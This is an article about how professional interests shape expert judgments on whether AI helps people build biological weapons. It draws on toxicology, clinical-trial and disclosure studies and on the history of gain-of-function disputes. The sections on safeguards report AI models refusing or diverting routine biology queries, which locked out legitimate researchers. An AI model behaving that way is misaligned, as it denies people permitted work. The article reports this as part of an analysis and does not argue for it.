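# Professional stakes of life scientists and the biodefense establishment in the debate over AI and biological weapons

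## The dispute over AI and biological weapons, and who has a stake in it

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins used to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans them but has no body to verify compliance. Since about 2023, when general-purpose AI models began to give competent answers about laboratory biology, governments have asked specialists whether these models enable more people to make such weapons. The specialists disagree, and many of them could gain or lose a grant, contract, mandate or job depending on the answer.

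The dispute is over whether AI materially helps people make biological weapons, how soon it will if it does not already, and what governments and companies should restrict as a result. A person's view on one of these questions does not determine their view on the others. For example, someone may think that AI already helps attackers but want controls on suppliers of synthetic DNA rather than on AI models.

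### Whether AI helps, and how soon

Most of the argument is about uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI than with the other resources available to them, such as textbooks and a search engine. A model that reproduces a published protocol gives little uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, found that AI systems match or exceed experts on many written tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems that come up in specialized laboratory work. Virologists answering within their own areas got 22.1 percent right and the leading model got 43.8 percent, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos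 and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). That model dates from 2025, and its successors are considerably stronger.

It is much less clear what such scores mean for the actual danger. Bengio and colleagues see "substantial uncertainty", since an attacker must also obtain equipment and regulated materials and then carry out complex procedures by hand. Much of that handwork depends on tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that AI does not supply it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds tacit knowledge in individuals' habits, in teams whose members each hold only part of it, and in the way an organization arranges its work. A chatbot gives only written instructions, even when they are correct,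 and a novice cannot spot any mistakes in them. Turning a microbe in a flask into a weapon also takes further stages, each requiring different skills.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have spent decades in laboratories. Olvera writes that people who want to cause harm tend to choose bombs, guns or cyberattacks, which are cheaper and easier to control than biological weapons. AI makes those attacks easier too, so Olvera doubts that it has yet changed which weapons people choose.

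Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, by contrast, argue that language models and open-source tools can replace some of the knowledge that once took decades to acquire, and they consider these lower barriers the most immediate danger. In the trials that Chan and colleagues review, gains were larger on computer tasks than in laboratory work, which gives both sides some support.

A decisive experiment is unlikely because testing whether AI helps people build a real weapon might break national security law or the BWC, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and some evaluators withhold their results because the details could help an attacker. AI companies produce or pay for a good share of the published evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has co-funded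 one uplift study.

That leaves much to judgment, and experts disagree widely even before considering AI. Olvera gives two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a policy research organization, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

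Estimates of timing vary as much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, July 2026) states that a major AI-enabled attack "may be possible within months or years". It cites several developers whose own tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Failing to rule out a risk is much weaker than showing that it exists, and in 2025 the companies themselves described their extra precautions as a response to risks they could not rule out. Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), where it wrote that, by its own assessments, its model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the user could not find anywhere else.

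Two weeks later Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on the subject, sounded calmer. Guerra told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI was advancing very fast in biology, but "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In September the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a survey of more than 100 national security experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70 percent of them thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who think AI already raises the risk with people who expect it to by 2029, so it is little help in judging which group is right.

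### What to restrict

Restrictions are hard to draw because much of biology is dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The sharpest arguments concern gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments may make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or more resistant to treatment. Scientists who do this work say it helps them understand how pandemics start, and they were defending it against calls for a ban long before chatbots existed.

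AI companies use filters, refusals and access rules, known as biological safeguards, to limit dangerous biological help from their models. At Anthropic, a small separate AI system called a classifier reads each request and passes any that look hazardous to an older, less capable model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries diverted in this way, knowing that this would turn away many harmless users. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests, but queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, and the company conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

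Such rules cover only the companies that adopt them. Besides the general-purpose models, there are hundreds of specialized programs for designing proteins or predicting how a virus will evolve, many of them free to download. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of these tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Some specialists therefore want to control the data used to train such tools. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, argued in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should keep their access to risky virus data, but that nobody should post it where strangers can download it anonymously. Guerra similarly proposes tiers of access based on how easily someone could misuse a dataset. Owens notes that closing off data may slow biology, which has advanced by sharing.

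Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that if the real obstacles to a weapon are expertise and organization, policy should start by making those harder to acquire, through export controls and inspections under the BWC. She would delay new rules for AI until someone has observed what working scientists can do with it.

### The four groups

A person or institution has a stake in this dispute if they would gain or lose money, freedom to work, a mandate, standing or employment depending on which view of the risk prevails. Bias is a systematic shift in judgment or public statements that comes from a stake rather than from the evidence. Most participants have a stake, but whether it biases them is a separate, empirical question.

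Virologists and other life scientists study how microbes live, spread and cause disease. Most work for universities, hospitals and government institutes, and public agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health pay for much of their research. If the alarmed view prevails, they may lose some of their freedom to run experiments, publish and share data, as well as access to the best AI models. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher's post on OpenAI's user forum, already complains of more than a year of refusals on routine tasks. It adds that scientists in countries such as Brazil, where equipment and software are scarcer, suffer most. This is one user's account, but it fits what Anthropic concedes about its own filters. The alarmed view can also bring virologists money, because governments that fear an attack fund research on dangerous pathogens,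 partly through defense agencies.

The arms-control world is small, consisting of the BWC's few staff in Geneva, the diplomats who meet there, and a circle of institutes and university programs. Member states pay for the treaty's meetings and staff, while governments and private foundations support most of the rest. Money is short, and Chan and colleagues list inadequate funding and weak enforcement among the troubles of international committees that try to set rules against misuse. A rising threat is a good argument for more funding and stronger enforcement. But it helps these institutions less if ministers decide that the danger lies with a handful of AI companies and focus on those, leaving the treaty as it was. An arms-control specialist can therefore doubt the AI threat and still want a stronger convention, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does.

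Biodefense firms sell medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests for biological attacks or epidemics), sensors and screening services. Their customers are usually governments, which buy products such as anthrax vaccine for an event that may never happen. Sales depend heavily on how likely officials think that event is, so the firms have an interest in officials being worried. They would also welcome the RAND report's argument that public health preparedness deters attackers, since it justifies buying before any outbreak. But many of them are biotechnology companies themselves, and limits on data, design tools and AI models would slow their own research. Talk of engineered pathogens might hurt a firm whose main product protects against a natural strain.

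Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, employ biosecurity staff to test those models for dangerous abilities, write the rules for the classifiers and advise on releases. They also pay outside consultants, testing firms and grantees to do related work. These people need the risk to be real, because otherwise the companies would have little reason to employ them. They also need it to look manageable, because the companies want to sell their models. Both needs are evident in Anthropic's August statement, which describes a possibly catastrophic danger and then explains that broad blocking spared the company a delay of weeks or months.

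Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor a low estimate of the risk, because it wants biologists as customers and cannot fully serve those it blocks. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, links to press reports that Anthropic bought the biotech startup Coefficient Bio for $400 million.

Outsiders disagree about what AI companies gain from their warnings. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wondered whether talk of AI doom was a ploy to raise a valuation before a stock market listing, and answered "I don't know". Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins. According to Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed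 Viruses* (2026), the disclosure intensified the debate over slowing AI down. A slowdown would cost an AI company a good deal.

Companies also differ from one another. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the company ran to see whether its model, Beam, gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than a rival model, Kimi K3. The report found a slight safety advantage for Beam and cautioned that a trial on paper does not measure tacit knowledge or laboratory skill. A firm that makes this comparison needs its own model to add little to what is already available, whether the overall risk is high or low.

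| Group | If the risk is judged high | If the risk is judged low |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and other life scientists | Limits on experiments, data and AI access; more biodefense grants | Freedom to work; less money for research on dangerous pathogens |
| Arms-control institutions | A stronger case for funds and inspections; attention may move to AI companies | Inspections and export controls stay central; neglect continues |
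| Sellers of defenses | Larger government orders; tighter limits on their own research | Fewer orders; open data and tools |
| Biosecurity staff of AI companies | Jobs, budgets and influence; delayed releases and calls to slow AI | Faster releases and more customers in biology; less need for the team |

### Why a stake does not refute a view

People on several sides already use stakes as an argument. Olvera writes that advocacy and policy organizations have incentives to focus on worst-case scenarios, and that this is a big reason why public discussion treats AI-enabled weapons as closer than practitioners do. *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology* describes academic work on how "perverse incentives facing security professionals" help create worry about dual-use biology. Both may be right about the incentives, but that would not change the size of the risk. Anthrax, for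 example, is deadly even though companies that sell anthrax vaccine have a financial reason to say so.

People can also form an opinion before they acquire a stake. Someone who becomes convinced that AI makes biological attacks more likely will look for work on the problem, and much of that work is at AI companies or at groups those companies fund. People's opinions would then correlate with who employs them even if pay had never changed anyone's opinion.

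It is also impractical to listen only to people without a stake. Experience with dangerous viruses comes from working with them for a living, so nearly all the people who know the subject best have a stake in it. They include Olvera's practitioners, who base their reassuring view on long laboratory experience and may have laboratories to protect.

Each group has incentives both to stress the risk and to play it down, so a critic can also find a motive for any opinion after the fact. The critic can say that a worried virologist wants a grant, or that a calm one wants to avoid interference. Because such an explanation is available for either opinion, it is not evidence of bias. Comparing people who have seen the same data but have different stakes, or one person's statements before and after a change of employer, would provide better evidence. Without such comparisons, a stake is a reason to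 check a person's claim against evidence that person did not produce, which is difficult because AI companies run so many of the tests themselves.

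## What studies of other fields show about interests and expert judgment

Researchers studying older disputes over chemicals, nuclear waste and medicines have compared experts who work with similar evidence but have different employers or funders. These comparisons are the best guide to how much a stake is likely to influence a specialist's opinion, and how it does so.

### Employers and judgments of chemical and nuclear risk

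Affiliation bias is the tendency of experts' risk judgments to vary with who employs them. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, found it among 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. (The full study came out in 1992, when Neil wrote as Nancy Kraus.)

One survey question was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Only 22 percent of industry toxicologists agreed, against 48.9 percent of academics and 52.7 percent of government employees. Yet the industry group had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests generally, and was more doubtful only when a test counted against a chemical. There are scientific reasons to be wary of such results, such as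 the enormous doses the animals often receive, but academics know those reasons too.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues asked the same question in Canada in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*). They wrote to all 490 members of the national toxicology society and received 150 replies. This time 42.1 percent of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 58.3 percent of academics and 56.4 percent of government employees. The three groups again hardly differed on the general reliability of animal tests. The pattern is the same but weaker, and with only 37 to 60 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in ten.

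Slovic and colleagues also warn that the groups differed in more than their employer. Academics did more research and worked more with animals, while industry toxicologists had more experience with human subjects and product testing. A toxicologist who has worked with human data for years might reasonably give less weight to rat studies, regardless of employer.

The evidence left much room for opinion. When the Canadian toxicologists read a summary of four animal studies of one chemical, only eight classified all four results the way an official panel had. Neil and colleagues call affiliation bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". If they are right, the bias should be at least as strong in a dispute where the decisive experiments are off limits.

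A larger survey separated the effect of scientists' employers from that of their training. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) questioned 1,011 scientists and engineers, mainly about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or in private research laboratories. The split between federal and state employees fits their employers' interests, because the federal government had to find a site for the waste and the states might have to host it.

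Differences between disciplines also matter in the debate over AI and biology. Virologists and computer scientists have different training, and they might disagree about the risk even if neither group had a stake in the debate. Anyone who compares AI company staff with university biologists without accounting for this could mistake the effect of training for the effect of a stake.

### Sponsorship and published results

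Medical research offers a harder test than a survey of opinions, which has few consequences. Companies pay for trials of their own products, and doctors act on the results. In 2017 Lundh and four co-authors updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

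Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results on a product's effectiveness (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. It had only four papers on harms, too few to support a finding.

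The usual signs of poor method do not explain the difference. Company-funded trials assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other trials did, and were better at keeping people unaware of who received which treatment (blinding). A sponsor can still influence the outcome in ways these checks miss, such as testing its drug against a weak competitor. It can also decline to pay for trials it expects to fail, which would raise the share of favorable results without making any of them wrong. But choosing trials this way would not explain another Cochrane finding, that the written conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did.

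Later evidence is mostly consistent with earlier findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those industry funded jointly with others. All of these trials had some industry funding, so there is no independently funded group for comparison.

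*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibers. Of the 40 industry trials, 32 reached a positive conclusion, as did 7 of the 11 with a declared non-industry funder. That ratio of about 1.26 is well inside Cochrane's range, but the review found no significant link between funder and conclusion because 11 trials were too few to detect a difference of that size.

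Research on AI has no equivalent of the Cochrane review, because most studies so far count financial ties rather than compare conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but left open whether this had affected the findings. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 percent of them between 2018 and 2022. Twelve percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funders and 2 percent of papers with none. This gap is evidence of influence but not of bias, because companies may produce it by picking strong researchers or supplying more computing power.

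*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring bias. The researchers collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, searched public records for recent links between the authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and found such links for 49 percent of the articles. Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. The companies presumably prefer attention to fall on users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to prove that money caused the pattern, but it suggests that a funder can influence a field through the questions researchers ask, even if every answer is correct.

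### Why disclosure can backfire

The usual remedy is for experts to declare their interests and for readers to discount what they say. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, has an unusually specific declaration. It lists three authors who work for Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, and states that several of the agenda's recommendations could expand the market for the company's services.

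Many authors do not declare their ties to companies. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample, 49 percent of the articles had a link to a company, but readers could find one somewhere in the text of only 20 percent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that five of a prominent policy proposal's seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that scientists generally know to declare payments and shares but disagree about whether to declare past grants or special access to data. It suggests that journals prompt authors more than once and that journalists routinely ask about funding.

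It is less clear that better disclosure would protect the reader. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and paid the others more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators paired with the second group received a note in large type explaining how the adviser was paid. The experimenters also paid every adviser for an accurate private estimate, which the estimator never saw.

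| How the adviser earned money | Private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's guess | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| From high guesses, undisclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but by less than $2.50, so their estimates were less accurate and they earned less, while the advisers earned more.

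Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to serve themselves once the listener has been warned.

In the coin experiment, most people underestimated the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Because of this weakness, the team ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when the estimator did not know of the conflict and $255,394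 when the estimator did.

Advisers outside a laboratory also have reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment with 72 people in which clients rated their advisers and could use the ratings to choose between them. Advisers showed no bias when their conflict of interest was undisclosed, but when it was disclosed, they valued a jar about 52 cents higher if they stood to gain from the client's choosing it. The conflict was mild, however, because advisers earned more from attracting a client than from steering one.

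Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay but often gave figures outside it, which feedback then exposed. Cain has some reputational interest in defending the earlier work, but the argument seems fair, and readers can check it against the designs of the rival experiments. Cain and Banker add that most conflicted advisers outside the laboratory are sincere, and that feedback rarely settles whether they were wrong. Both points apply well to forecasts of biological attack. An expert who puts the yearly chance at 1 percent and one who puts it at 5 percent could both go decades without being corrected.

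### Three routes from stake to opinion

Experts' opinions can correlate with their stakes because of selection, gradual influence or strategic speech. These three explanations have different implications for how much to trust what an expert says.

Selection means that the opinion came first, as when people already worried about AI and biology look for work on the problem. Employers and funders select too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce findings it welcomes, without any of them changing their research. Selection alone doesn't bias anyone's judgment, but it makes a panel unrepresentative if the organizers recruit from one kind of employer.

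Gradual influence changes what a person sincerely believes. People share certain assumptions with their colleagues, see some kinds of evidence every day at work and never see others, and find it uncomfortable to conclude that their job is pointless or harmful. Cain and Banker describe physicians who put their patients first and still honestly believe, in doubtful cases, that the best treatment is the one that pays.

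In strategic speech, an expert's public statements change while their private beliefs stay the same. The expert may exaggerate, but it is easier to emphasize some facts over others or to keep quiet. An expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have to keep quiet.

The coin experiment isolates strategic speech fairly well. The experimenters assigned incentives to advisers at random, which rules out selection, and a single session leaves little time for gradual influence. Advisers with a disclosed conflict gave public advice that was $7.68 higher than that of advisers paid for accuracy. Their private estimates were only $1.33 higher, which could be due to chance. Cain suggests that this small difference might still mean that some advisers had begun to persuade themselves.

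In real careers all three routes are open at once. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more skeptical than frontier company staff that AI could improve itself explosively. Perhaps working at such a company makes this seem plausible, or perhaps people who already find it plausible go to work there. Interviews at a single point in time cannot settle that. To separate the routes, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare what they say in public with what they say when nobody can identify them. The patterns to look for are roughly these:

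| Route | Opinion before the job or grant | Private estimates during it | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already differs from that of peers | Match public statements | Opinion stays as it was |
| Gradual influence | Resembles that of peers, then drifts | Match public statements | Opinion fades slowly or persists |
| Strategic speech | Resembles that of peers | Differ from public statements | Public statements change soon |

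Field and colleagues included four former employees of frontier companies, who are the right people for such a comparison, but four is too few. Former employees' views are also hard to interpret, because people often leave an employer after coming to disagree with it. Forecasts that people recorded before they were looking for a job would be more useful.

Anonymity only partly limits the effect of interests on expert ratings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected anonymous ratings from 272 experts and argue that this limited the effect of individual interests. Anonymity should free experts from worrying about what an employer will think. But those who have sincerely adopted their employer's outlook will give the same answers anonymously, and anonymity doesn't change who joined the field. Someone who wants to shift the published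 average can also do so anonymously.

### How much to discount an interested expert

An expert's stake in a question makes their statement less informative but rarely worthless, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a listener thinks a risk is equally likely to be high or low, and asks an expert, who answers "high" or "low". In 100 such cases, the risk is actually high in 50.

A neutral expert says "low" in 40 of the 50 low-risk cases (80 percent) and in 10 of the 50 high-risk cases (20 percent). The listener therefore hears "low" 50 times, and the risk is high in 10 of those cases. Hearing "low" should cut the listener's probability of high risk from 50 percent to 20 percent.

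An expert with a stake in saying "low" says it more readily, in 45 of the 50 low-risk cases (90 percent) and 25 of the 50 high-risk ones (50 percent). The listener hears "low" 70 times, and the risk is high in 25 of those cases, so hearing "low" reduces the probability of high risk only from 50 to 36 percent. The listener should take a "high" from this expert seriously, because the expert says it in 25 high-risk cases and only 5 low-risk ones. It raises the probability of high risk to 83 percent, compared with 80 percent after a "high" from the neutral expert.

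Under Bayes' theorem, the odds of high risk after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the chance of hearing that answer when the risk is high, divided by the chance of hearing it when the risk is low. It is 20/80, or one quarter, when a neutral expert says "low", and 50/90, or five ninths, when an interested expert does. The closer the ratio is to one, the less the listener learns. If an expert would say "low" whatever the facts, the ratio is exactly one and the listener should ignore the answer.

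In this example, a statement against interest, meaning one that would hurt the speaker's interests if it prevailed, deserves only slightly more weight, and even that depends on the figures. The extra weight would vanish if the interested expert wrongly said "high" in 12.5 percent of low-risk cases instead of 10 percent. The stake mainly reduces the weight of answers that serve it.

The listener also has to know whether the expert gains or loses by calling the risk high. Suppose the expert gains, and says "high" in 90 percent of high-risk cases and 50 percent of low-risk ones. Then hearing "high" should raise the probability of high risk from 50 percent to only 64 percent. A listener who thought the expert was speaking against interest would raise it to 83 percent. This mistake is easy to make with virologists, because the same alarm may both restrict their freedom and bring them grants.

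Disclosing an interest can change the expert's behavior as well as the listener's. If disclosure led the expert to say "low" in 70 percent of high-risk cases instead of 50, the correct probability of high risk after hearing "low" would be 44 percent. A listener who had correctly discounted for the old behavior would still estimate 36 percent.

### Why experts with a common funder count for less

Policymakers usually look for agreement among experts, and ten experts who agree sound much more convincing than one. How much their agreement should count depends on whether they make their mistakes independently.

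If ten people estimate a quantity and their errors are unrelated, high guesses tend to cancel out low ones. If they all rely on the same data or have the same reason to lean one way, their errors point in the same direction and averaging removes much less. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. When n experts are equally accurate and each pair of them has the same correlation, their average is as precise as that of this many independent experts:

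n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same formula to discount answers from people in one household or village. It comes from the variance of an average. If n errors are unrelated, the variance of their average is the variance of a single error divided by n, and a correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Adding more of the same experts hardly helps, since a hundred would be equivalent to 1.98 and no number would be equivalent to more than 2. Variety helps much more. If the ten belonged to two groups of five, with different funders and no correlation between the groups, they would be equivalent to 3.3 independent experts.

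Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between experts' errors, for specialists in AI and biology. Errors can correlate for reasons other than a shared funder, since experts who read the same papers or trained in the same laboratories will also tend to be wrong together. A shared funder also does not guarantee a high correlation, because a foundation may deliberately support people who disagree.

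Still, funding in a small field can be concentrated among a few researchers. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, only 21 percent of authors had an identifiable company tie, but the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in the leading journals almost always had a tie, as did about a third of the academic editors. The most prominent experts were therefore far more connected to the companies than the field as a whole. A few companies and foundations likewise pay for much of the work on AI and biology.

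The formula treats errors as random, with an average of zero. If all ten experts underestimate a risk for the same reason, their average underestimates it too, and a government can't correct this by consulting more experts like them.

### Limits for AI and biology

None of these figures applies directly to the dispute over AI and biological weapons. A company that sponsors a drug trial has an obvious interest in one result. Stakes in biosecurity often favor both sides of the dispute, so a study that sorted specialists by employer might find no difference even if stakes were swaying individuals' judgments in opposite directions.

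Most of this research also concerns different kinds of stake, such as sales, salaries and sponsorship, while virologists mainly risk losing freedom to work and treaty bodies risk losing a mandate. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cautioned in 2013 that researchers knew less about the effect of company money on basic science than on clinical trials, although it found the existing evidence "not reassuring". The disclosure experiments are even less comparable, because the students in them played for a few dollars, had no careers to protect or professional code to follow, and would probably never meet the person they were advising again.

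Bias is also harder to measure in this debate. An experimenter can count the money in a jar of coins, and Cochrane could compare hundreds of trials of similar products, but researchers have no comparable way to check estimates of the probability of an attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon. They can measure how far groups of experts differ from one another, but not how far each is from the truth. If AI company staff are more worried than academics, either group could be the biased one.

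Unequal access to evidence may be the most serious obstacle. The Canadian toxicologists all read the same summary of four animal studies. Staff at AI companies see test results that their employers do not publish, and government scientists see classified intelligence. If they are more or less alarmed than outsiders, the reason may be the evidence they have seen.

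## What virologists and microbiologists have said, from gain-of-function research to AI safeguards

Virologists were defending their freedom to experiment more than ten years before people began asking chatbots about viruses. Readers can compare their letters and statements from those years with what they now say about AI to see whether the arguments are the same. The earlier disputes also show what virologists stand to lose, since the US government has twice stopped funding some of this research and in 2026 decided to ban part of it.

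### Disputes over risky experiments, 2011 to 2023

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but spread poorly between people. A US advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year. The board reversed its position in March after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in nature, while critics feared an accident or someone copying the work.

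The next dispute was about research funding. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and mislaid vials of smallpox, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scientists had already split over such experiments that summer. The Cambridge Working Group, which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch helped organize, wanted to curtail them until someone had weighed their risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included many virologists, answered that researchers could do the work safely and that it was necessary for medicine. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing the riskiest proposals case by case.

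The Covid-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that a laboratory had started it, made the argument much more hostile. In January 2023 Felicia Goodrum and more than 150 other virologists defended their field in *Virology under the Microscope*, a commentary in journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). They wrote that gain-of-function methods had contributed to vaccines and treatments, that the term covers much ordinary biology, and that the United States already regulated dangerous work closely. By then many of the people they were addressing had stopped trusting them, so virologists had more at stake than grants and the right to publish.

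### The 2025 suspensions and the 2026 ban

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) responded the next day in *Pausing Research Not a Path to Better Biosafety & Biosecurity* (2025). The society objected that the order left its definitions, deadlines and fit with existing rules unclear. It wrote that institutional, state and federal rules already kept pathogen research safe, and that a pause would slow work on disease and drive talented people out of the field. It also pointed out that the president was proposing to cut the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget by 44 percent, which would leave little money for safe laboratories.

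NIH carried out the order in June. According to its notice, which the University of Maine forwarded to its researchers, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. It suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the American rules. Scientists quoted in the report found this odd because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

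Tuberculosis became the main example for the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). In July 2025 the society wrote to the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, on behalf of 40 organizations. Its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025) objected that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years, and had thereby stopped the development of drugs and diagnostic tests. The signatories repeated that such research already faced a high level of review, and said that agencies and staff disagreed about what the order meant. The American Society for Virology signed, as did groups with no laboratories to protect, such as Families Fighting Flu and Stop TB USA.

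A year later, the government published the promised policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is dated July 20 and which agencies released on July 28. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier rules had added reviews, but this policy bars federal money for work that leads to any of seven listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the return of an extinct pathogen.

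| Type of work | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of a listed outcome | Banned, if the consequences for society could be serious |
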